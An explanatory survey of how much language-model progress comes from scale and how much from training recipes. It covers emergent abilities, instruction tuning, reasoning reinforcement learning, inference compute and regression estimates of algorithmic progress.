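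Format probably explains only part of the MMLU result. Du and colleagues also used RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice questions in a similar format, and scores on it improved from the start. They suggest that MMLU's questions are harder. On GSM8K, the practice taught mathematics as well as format, since it included 600,000 mathematics problems. That result shows that a small amount of suitable data can supply what newer models had, which makes their lead a narrow recipe gain.

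Pretraining recipes may have kept improving even though the remaining difference was only half a point. Many newer models are small and trained far past the compute-optimal point, which wastes compute. Llama 3 8B, for example, matched Llama 2 70B with similar compute and about a ninth of the parameters. If newer models still tied with older ones, some other part of their recipe was probably better. The adjustment still adds to the doubt about Patel and Han's twelvefold gain from newer training text, which they measured mostly with multiple-choice tests.

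### A different training objective

Most large language models learn only by next-token prediction. *UL2* (2022) instead proposed a mixture of three kinds of task: filling in short gaps in a passage, filling in long or numerous gaps, and continuing a passage from its opening. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) briefly trained finished PaLM models further on this mixture and named the results U-PaLM. For the 540-billion-parameter model, the extra training used 1.3 billion tokens from the same data, 0.16% of the original amount.

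A U-PaLM made from a half-trained PaLM roughly matched the fully trained PaLM's average score on 26 language tasks, though the fully trained PaLM had used 2.35 times as much compute. The largest U-PaLM beat the largest PaLM on 19 of 21 hard BIG-bench tasks, and averaged 67.7 across all 21, compared with PaLM's 64.3. Tay and colleagues had chosen many of these tasks because PaLM's scores stayed flat at 8 and 62 billion parameters and jumped at 540 billion. On some of them, such as checking a claim against a text, U-PaLM's scores already jumped at 62 billion.

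U-PaLM with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion on two tasks. One is to decide whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the starting point, and the other is to identify the shape that a list of drawing commands produces. The result on the walking task is less impressive because there are only two possible answers and the largest PaLM scored 55%, barely above chance. On MMLU, the new objective raised the largest model's score by only 1.4 points.

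Tay and colleagues changed the attention pattern along with the objective. In PaLM, each token can attend only to earlier text, while in U-PaLM, tokens in the opening part of a text can attend in both directions within that part, which should help with these two tasks. The extra stage also used a low learning rate, which can by itself improve a model late in training. A stricter test would continue training PaLM at the same low rate with its original objective. So the thresholds on these tasks depended on the recipe, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the objective.

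Researchers also made the opposite mistake, attributing a failure to the training objective when more scale was enough to fix it. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected the next-token objective or the one-directional design, and proposed a model of similar size that reads in both directions. According to Wei and colleagues, Chinchilla failed too. PaLM then beat chance with the next-token objective and no major design change, but only at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times the compute of the 62-billion-parameter version. This shows that scale was enough, at least with PaLM's data, though a different objective might have worked at a smaller size.

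### Instruction tuning and the small models that followed

Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it will follow new ones. When Google researchers introduced the method in a model called Flan, it appeared to work only at large scale, because it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at 68 billion. Soon afterwards, Sanh and colleagues got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design, an encoder-decoder, which processes the whole input before it generates any output. The apparent need for large scale was therefore specific to one design and one way of tuning it.

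OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, is the best-known case of post-training outweighing size. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models on examples of good answers and then used reinforcement learning from human ratings. Human raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The raters judged how well each model handled ordinary requests, which a base model often fails to follow, so their preference doesn't mean that the smaller model contained as much knowledge. Only the smaller model had the extra training, so the comparison can't show what size contributes when both models have it.

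These results are now history, and small models have improved a great deal since. MMLU allows a rough comparison over time, with compute calculated as 6ND:

| Model | Parameters | Training compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 43.9% |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 69.3% |
| DataComp-LM, short run (2024) | 6.9 billion | 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 38.3% |
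| DataComp-LM, long run (2024) | 6.9 billion | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 66.2% |

Wei and colleagues had listed MMLU as an ability that emerged in GPT-3 only at 175 billion parameters. Four years after GPT-3, a model with 6.9 billion parameters scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, with about a fiftieth of GPT-3's training compute. The longer run beat GPT-3 by 20 points with a third of its compute. These gains came from the recipe, but they reflect avoiding GPT-3's poor split between parameters and tokens as well as better filtering, and the filter favoured text that resembles instructions and answers. Llama 3 8B is also small, but it took more than twice GPT-3's compute to train, so its success is partly due to scale. Developers have since raised small models' scores in other ways, including reinforcement learning for reasoning.

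### Why equal loss can mean equal ability

Du and colleagues' experiments suggest that thresholds are better described by training loss than by model size. They compared models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points during training and plotted test scores against training loss. The points for all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained on more text did as well as a large one trained on less when their losses were equal. Meta's first Llama models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, mostly followed a common curve of their own. Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability as one that appears below a certain loss, which a developer can reach with more parameters or more tokens.

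Their models shared the same data, tokenizer and design. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed these one at a time and examined more than 6,000 saved models from different stages of training. They related a model's loss on general text, Lₓ, to its loss on the correct answers to test questions, Lᵧ, with the formula

Lᵧ ≈ K(Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + Eᵧ

Eₓ and Eᵧ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given text collection can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. If a change to the training recipe does not shift the curve, two models with the same general loss should do equally well on the test.

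Changes in model size, passage length and optimizer settings had almost no effect on the curve, and the tokenizer usually had little. More surprisingly, neither did replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a design that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Four models of about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, show the difference:

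| Design | Training text | Loss on educational web pages | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 4.46 | 3.26 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

All four models predict the educational pages about equally well. The models trained on the Pile, a collection of curated sources, are much better at MMLU's exam questions, while those trained on C4's ordinary web pages are better at HellaSwag's questions about everyday situations. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so two models can reach the same loss with different strengths. Models trained on the same text tend to have a similar balance of strengths, whatever their design.

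Scale and design therefore affect ability mostly through the general loss that a model reaches. Data also affect how well a given loss carries over to a particular task. If the training data match, a comparison of two optimizers or designs by loss should also hold for abilities. But loss can miss much of the benefit of better data.

Models with the same loss do not always perform equally well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite work by Saunshi and colleagues in which deepening a model during training changed the relation between loss and test accuracy. Du and colleagues cite a study in which models with equal pretraining loss performed differently after fine-tuning. In their own experiments, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used small models and measured the loss on answers rather than accuracy. One of their Mamba models never scored above chance on ARC Challenge, although its loss on the answers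 fell along the usual curve.

### Where size still counts

Some abilities seem to remain more dependent on size than MMLU scores do. A model that answers from memory must store facts in its parameters, and a small network has less room for them. Smith, Shock and colleagues tested this in *Predictable Confabulations* (May 2026) using academic references, which models often invent. The researchers asked 16 dense models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, for ten references on each of 24 topics. An automatic service checked whether each work existed and its details were right, and another model judged its relevance. Together these gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

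The quality of the models' references followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the logarithm of model size and the logarithm of the number of published works on the topic. Size alone explained 42% of the variation, and the number of works another 18%. In the fitted curve, a tenfold increase in model size improves quality as much as a roughly 1,600-fold increase in the number of publications on the topic. The base version of Llama 405B got 72% of its references fully right, compared with 63% at 70 billion parameters and 30% at 8 billion. Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median work that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

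Small modern models still have this limit. Qwen3 8B scored only 0.054 and gave "Smith" as a first author in all 24 topics. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 publications. According to the formula, a model would need tens of trillions of parameters to reach 0.90 on the dropout topic. A developer could avoid much of the expense of building a model that large by letting the model look references up.

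Training recipe also affects recall: models of the same size but different training differed by as much as 0.23, and Llama models did consistently better than their size predicted. Smith and colleagues compared existing models, so they could not vary size while holding training compute or data fixed. They also had to estimate from publication counts how often each topic occurs in the training text. One of them co-founded the service that checked the references. In a comparison with human judgements that excluded that author's ratings, the service never accepted an invented reference.

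Ravulapalli and Chadha (September 2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, first found what looked like a strong effect of recipe. They gave models a list that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and then asked which task belonged to one of the names. They measured the number of pairs at which a model's recall fell halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Among 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the median was 3 pairs for models with recipes from before 2023 and 16 for those with newer ones.

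When recall was measured in finer steps for models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the 0.82 power of model size, and an effect of recipe was no longer detectable after controlling for size. But this analysis included only 11 models, three of them modern. Its confidence interval for the effect of newer recipes at a given size runs from about a 40% reduction in capacity to about a 44% increase.

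The result also may not extend to larger models. In the broader comparison, Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters handled between 3 and 6 pairs. Qwen2.5 went from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters to at least 24, the most the test could measure, at 3 billion. This difference between the two families is hard to explain if the training recipe doesn't matter. Instruction tuning and later post-training made no measurable difference to OLMo 2, which handled 16 pairs at every stage.

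Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained a 5-million-parameter network directly on the task, and it learned to handle about 3.7 pairs. They measured its performance differently from that of the pretrained models, so the figures aren't comparable. Still, Pythia's smallest model has 14 times as many parameters and barely beat chance with a single pair.

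## Reasoning training and longer thinking

Instruction tuning used so little compute that counting it as part of the recipe caused few problems. Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, are harder to classify as a change in scale or recipe. Their developers use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and training makes the chains that lead to correct answers more likely.

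Progress at the frontier sped up at about the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards on an index that combines many benchmarks. The estimated turning point comes some months before o1, so the timing matches only roughly.

Reinforcement learning improves the training recipe, but it also increases scale in two ways. It uses a growing amount of training compute, and the resulting models use much more compute for each answer. The usual training total, 6ND, leaves out the compute used for answers.

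### What grew and what it cost

Separating the effects of scale and recipe in reasoning training requires separate accounts of post-training compute, compute per answer, and the quality of the training tasks and methods. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a well-documented case because the developer names the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes applying only reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with simple rules that rewarded correct answers in the right format. The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the compute for this training at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute.

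The 62-point gain can't come from a larger pretraining run, because pretraining was identical before and after. But R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily longer during training. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the average length jumped. Sampling 16 answers to each question and taking the most common one raised the score to 86.7%, which required no further training but used 16 times the compute per question.

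The total compute used for reasoning across many answers can soon exceed training compute. A model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters, uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token it generates. If reasoning adds 15,000 tokens to each answer, it adds about 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer. After about 280 million answers, the added compute would equal the 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Chinchilla.

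Improvements to tasks and methods are recipe changes, but they can also require more compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that rewarding only the final result takes little compute but teaches the model little per attempt, while using another model to score the intermediate steps increases the compute needed for training.

### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied it to the move from ordinary to reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), using pretraining compute as the unit.

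They first fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then paired a reasoning model with the ordinary model from which it was probably made. They found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the ordinary model's compute. For o1 at its high reasoning setting and GPT-4o, this gave a gain of about 9x on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Other benchmarks and model pairs gave gains between 1x and 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x.

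The method is biased because later GPT models had better recipes as well as more compute, and the fitted curve includes the gains from both as if they came from compute. This makes the curve too steep, so the method would underestimate how much extra compute is needed to match o1. The small number of data points, possible leaks of test questions, and guesses about which model was built from which could shift the estimate in either direction.

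Ho and Berg consider the gain comparable to those from many earlier post-training techniques, but more widely useful. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on only about 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg could check. Tasks that benefited little included guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. Ho and Berg also thought it plausible that the gain was larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks, but Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a 77-fold gain from the Transformer at 2017 budgets, which makes that doubtful.

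### One pair of models, divided several ways

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Ho and Berg assumed that it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. This assumption is plausible but not certain, because Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off an "upgraded version" of the earlier model.

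Ho and Berg expect that the reasoning models they studied took less than 20% more training compute than their ordinary counterparts. If Claude's total gain was tenfold and its training compute rose by the full 20%, the extra compute accounts for only 8% of the gain on a log scale. An analyst who counts only training FLOP would therefore attribute over 90% of the gain to the recipe.

With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, so Ho and Berg split the credit evenly between reasoning training and longer thinking. But even with thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the half they attributed to training came from longer answers.

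The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), corrected for this using the same data. He drew a line through the new model's scores at different answer lengths and extended it back to the length of the old model's answers. The distance from the old model's score up to this line is the gain at equal length:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal answer length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
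|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers to the MATH problems had about 30 times as many tokens as the old model's. Ord concludes that most of the gain came from compute per answer, and adds that if the new model's base improved in any other way, reinforcement learning contributed even less. Scores can't follow a straight line all the way to 100%, but he found that S-shaped curves led to the same conclusion.

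This calculation counts reinforcement learning first and longer thinking second. Reversing the order requires the old model's score with 30 times as many tokens, which neither Ord nor Ho and Berg had. If the extra tokens would not have helped the old model, longer thinking would add 0 points on MATH by itself, and reinforcement learning would add all 34. Averaging the two orders would then give reinforcement learning 20 points and longer thinking 14. Ord says the training taught the model to use long chains productively, so the 28 points this calculation assigns to longer thinking belong to both changes jointly.

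Older models can also benefit from extra compute by making many attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result was that the trained model did better with one attempt, but the original model solved more problems with 1,024. Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer among them. The result still suggests that the old model's gain from extra compute isn't zero, which would shift some credit back to compute per answer.

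Outsiders can't hold the quality of Anthropic's tasks and methods fixed, since that would require retraining Claude with poorer ones. The 6-point difference at equal length therefore combines any effect of training compute with any effect of the tasks and methods.

### Whether frontier models share a base

If several successive frontier models had the same base, their improvement could not have come from more pretraining. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) assert that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, and that post-training alone produced 18 months of gains, but they cite no statement from OpenAI. Ho and Berg also considered GPT-4o a plausible base for o3, but thought it very possible that OpenAI had used GPT-4.1 instead. The evidence for a shared base is therefore much weaker for these models than for R1-Zero.

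Total training compute can fall from one model to the next while post-training compute rises, and showing this doesn't require models that share a base. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis that found GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling post-training on a smaller model.

Even if the models were confirmed to share a base model, that would rule out only pretraining as the cause. According to Khatri and colleagues, compute for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Other developers used much less. Kourabi and Patel estimate that post-training took about 5% as much compute as pretraining at Alibaba's Qwen, and probably less than that for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

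### Why the same training helps some base models more

The value of reinforcement learning also depends on the pretraining that came before it. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by applying the same post-training recipe to successive checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. The task was to write instructions for practical goals, such as selling a share of a jointly owned flat. Another model, with 8 billion parameters, checked the instructions for any error serious enough to make them fail. Its verdicts matched those of the majority of human raters on 80.5% of a sample.

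The recipe consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning added between 3.4 and 5.4 points at every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points after 10% of OLMo's pretraining and 20.3 points after all of it. Nearly 17 of those 20.3 points required both reinforcement learning and the other 90% of pretraining. Someone who compared only the final model before and after post-training would credit the recipe with all 20.3.

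Chang and colleagues designed the experiment to check whether the model was just learning the expected format, which a weak checkpoint could have learned as easily as a strong one. The reward also kept answers close to a reference length, so longer answers probably don't explain the gain. But the experiment covered one model and one kind of task, and a late checkpoint may differ from an early one in learning rate as well as in tokens processed.

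A larger set of experiments found the same pattern. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess because they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible moves, and used reinforcement learning on puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they derived the formula

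R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles solved on the first try, L the pretraining loss, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the compute for reinforcement learning and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The first term is the score at the reference amount, which rises as pretraining loss falls. The second is the gain from further reinforcement learning. Its slope, g, grows with the logarithm of T and, more weakly, with model size. Pretraining therefore raises the score and increases the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

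Shen and colleagues then repeated the test on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They took 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens of pretraining and lowered the learning rate separately for each, which removes one of the doubts about the OLMo 3 experiment. Checkpoints with more pretraining again scored higher and improved faster.

The chess formula also gives the best split of a total compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning should take about 20% of the compute when the best model size for the budget is 50 million parameters, and 28% when it is 680 million. These percentages may not apply to language models, but they imply that reinforcement learning's share should grow with the budget without reducing the need for pretraining. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, additional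 pretraining often helped more than additional reinforcement learning.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri and colleagues held the base model fixed and varied the methods and compute of reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They described each method with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the method's ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half the total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1, the score is 40% after 2,000 GPU-hours, 56% after 20,000 and just under 60% after 200,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 16 points and the second adds 3.

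Different methods had different ceilings. In an early version of the method, calculating the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter model at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because three runs of the final method differed by only about 2 points either way. According to these fits, the early version could never reach 55% without the higher precision, so the compute-equivalent gain at that score has no finite value. Yet when Khatri and colleagues removed the higher precision from their finished method, the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling hardly changed. Other improvements had apparently made it unnecessary for that model, though it still helped a larger one.

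Scale mattered in the same experiments. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters beat the 8-billion-parameter model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The two models also differed in pretraining, so size may not be the only reason. Raising the maximum answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but raised the best score that training could reach, so that limit depends partly on compute per answer.

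A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run correctly predicted the score at 100,000. That test used new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues also tested other subjects, and their curves gave good predictions of mathematics scores at up to almost twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord uses OpenAI's published charts to compare the returns from using more compute per answer with those from more reinforcement learning. On the o1 chart, about 100 times more compute per answer raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points for compute per answer and 16 for reinforcement learning. Ord concludes that going from 20% to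 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times more of it. On a later chart covering o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

These increases were practical only because reinforcement learning started with so little compute. If it grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by 9%. Once it equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord reads a chart from xAI as showing that Grok 4's reinforcement learning compute had matched its pretraining compute by July 2025.

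Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), replying to Ord, agrees that the gains come largely with longer answers but doubts his figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart, and Ord had to estimate slopes from a few points. The slope also depends on the reinforcement learning method. Khatri and colleagues' final method improved more than twice as fast as a common older one, though with far less compute than o1 or o3. Ord's ratio therefore describes OpenAI's recipe of that period better than reinforcement learning in general.

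The compute needed per answer can also fall over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of the apparent need for more compute per answer is therefore temporary, and better recipes later remove it.

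### Gains that shrank when others tested them

Many published improvements in reasoning training did not hold up when *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested open models with the same software and hardware and with suitable settings for each model. AIME has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Changing only the random seed used to generate answers produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on the tests the paper examined, and changing the computer moved one model's AIME score by up to 8 points. The paper therefore averaged ten runs on each year's AIME.

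Several of the models had started from the same small model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and had then received further reinforcement learning:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 24.0% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

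Open-RS's developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They judged only DeepScaleR's gains robust across benchmarks. Several other models improved more on the 2024 questions than on the 2025 ones, which suggests that their developers fitted their methods to the older test.

Reinforcement learning helped more when it began from a base model. A method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, a larger set of competition problems. But Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, so comparing Oat-Zero only with the base model made it look more effective than it was. Open Reasoner Zero was an exception, beating the instruction-tuned version of its base model on five of six tests.

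Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by larger models gave more consistent gains. OpenThinker, a small model trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the model it started from. Its training examples came from DeepSeek-R1, so counting only the small model's own compute leaves out much of what produced the improvement.

All these models had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Random variation as large as Hochlehnert and colleagues measured could not produce R1-Zero's 62-point gain. Results can depend on the base model even when the training data are identical. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

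## What statistics on released models can attribute

Hochlehnert and colleagues could retest reasoning models because anyone can download them. Analysts who want to include the leading commercial models have to rely on regressions instead. The regressions all indicate that recipes have improved quickly, but their estimates of the speed differ by a factor of ten or more. For frontier models, how much progress is attributed to scale and how much to recipes also depends on compute figures that companies have not published.

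### How a regression divides the credit

The simplest regression assumes that a model's score S depends on its training compute C and its release date t, in years:

S = a + k log₁₀ C + gt

If ten times more compute adds k points, and a year of better recipes adds g points at fixed compute, then the year's recipe improvements have the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(g/k). If k is 10 and g is 5, this factor is about 3.2.

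Suppose the best model's score rises by 15 points a year while its compute grows tenfold. Let k be the points gained from a tenfold increase in compute, and g the points gained per year from recipe changes. Any k and g that add up to 15 fit these figures, so the share due to compute could be anything from none of the gain to all of it. To determine k and g, the analyst needs a model whose compute departs from the trend. If a new model has the same compute as last year's best model and scores 5 points higher, g must be 5 and k must be 10.

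The answer now depends on that one unusual model. If its laboratory is better than the one that made last year's best model, g includes a lasting difference between laboratories as well as a year of progress. If its developer trained it on a larger model's answers, its recorded compute is too low and g is too high.

### A halving time of about eight months

Ho and colleagues gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on one of three standard text collections. They used at most three models from any paper, tried about 90 versions of their formula, and judged each version by how well it predicted the results of models left out of the fit.

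In Ho and colleagues' formula, progress shrinks the parameter and data terms of the scaling law every year. If a year of progress multiplies the data term B/Dᵝ by e^(−y), a developer without that progress would need e^(y/β) times as many tokens to get the same reduction. The tokens needed for a given result therefore halve every (β/y) × ln 2 years. Ho and colleagues calculated the rate for parameters in the same way and added the two rates, because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

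"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the slow end of the interval would compound to a total gain of about 190 times, and the fast end to about 17 million times. The published version kept the estimate of about eight months but widened the interval to 2 to 22 months.

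The estimates are uncertain partly because quite different formulas fit the data almost equally well. Versions that let progress change how steeply loss falls with scale predicted the left-out models nearly as accurately as the chosen version. We therefore can't tell from these data whether gains depend on scale, although Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments that they do. Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's essay that small changes to the fitting procedure could also shift most of the estimated gain from better use of data to better use of parameters, although the total was more stable.

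Ho and colleagues estimated that software progress from 2014 to 2023 was worth about 22,000 times more compute, while actual training compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, compute gets 58% of the credit. They also calculated Shapley values for the fall in perplexity between pairs of models:

| Older model | Newer model | Share from parameters and tokens | Share from recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
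| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

These shares divide an improvement in perplexity, not growth in effective compute, so they need not match the 58%. They also depend on the period. Developers increased compute especially fast around 2018 and 2019, which makes the share attributed to recipes smaller in the last row.

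### When laboratories choose their own scale

Whitfill objects that this formula gives every laboratory the same recipe quality on a given date. Whitfill adds a term, ε, for how much better or worse a laboratory's recipe is than the average at the time. In a simplified case where only data limit the loss, the relation is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − yt − βε

Ho and colleagues' regression leaves out ε, and this omission causes the selection bias that Whitfill warns of. If better laboratories use more tokens, the regression overestimates β and so underestimates the rate of progress, y/β. If they use fewer, it underestimates β and overestimates the rate.

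To see how large the error could be, Whitfill kept the dates and dataset sizes of Ho and colleagues' models but generated artificial losses in which efficiency improved by 45% a year. The regression estimated progress at only 16.5% a year when recipe quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These estimates depend on how much Whitfill assumed laboratories differ. Nobody knows the true correlation or even its sign, so analysts can't simply correct for it.

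Whitfill also roughly estimates the actual error. β is about 0.37 in experiments with a fixed recipe, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. If selection bias explains the whole difference, their estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. Ho has called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

This part of the critique is weaker than it looks because the two exponents apply to different quantities. The experimental β applies only to the data term. Ho and colleagues' preferred formula omits E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, so its exponents must fit that part too. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens has a loss of about 2.63, of which the data term is only 0.46. Training on 1% more tokens lowers the data term by 0.37% but the whole loss by only 0.06%.

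A formula without E should therefore give an exponent far below 0.37 even if there is no selection bias. Leaving out E also shrinks the yearly term, and Ho and colleagues report that the omission made little difference to the halving time. Whitfill acknowledges that the two exponents could differ for many reasons. The simulation is the stronger argument, and it applies to almost every regression on released models.

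### Five methods and five rates

Older text collections are of little use for comparing recent models, and a single benchmark soon becomes too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its formula gives each model a capability M and each benchmark a difficulty H:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(M − H)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, and this overlap makes it possible to place all the models on one scale, even those with no benchmark in common.

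To separate compute from recipe, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in a family share nearly the same data and methods. Within these families, ten times more compute raised capability by an average of 0.39 units. After subtracting this effect from the most capable models of each period, they found that the remainder rose by about 0.30 units a year, equal to the gain from using about six times more compute.

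Other reasonable methods gave very different answers from much the same data:

| Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of compute taken from Llama families | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| The same, following the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| Effect of compute taken from all models | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Compute and date fitted together | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
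| Successively cheaper models at one level of capability | 10 times | 2 to 400 |

Most of the uncertainty in the first row comes from the effect of compute. Llama 2 models gained much more from extra compute than Llama 3.1 models did, so the estimated rate of recipe progress is 4 times a year using Llama 2 and 20 times a year using Llama 3.1. Models in the same family may not share exactly the same recipe either. Meta trained Llama 3 8B much further past the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters than Llama 3.1 405B. If Meta had split the small model's compute better between parameters and training data, extra compute would appear to help less within the family, and the estimated rate would be even higher.

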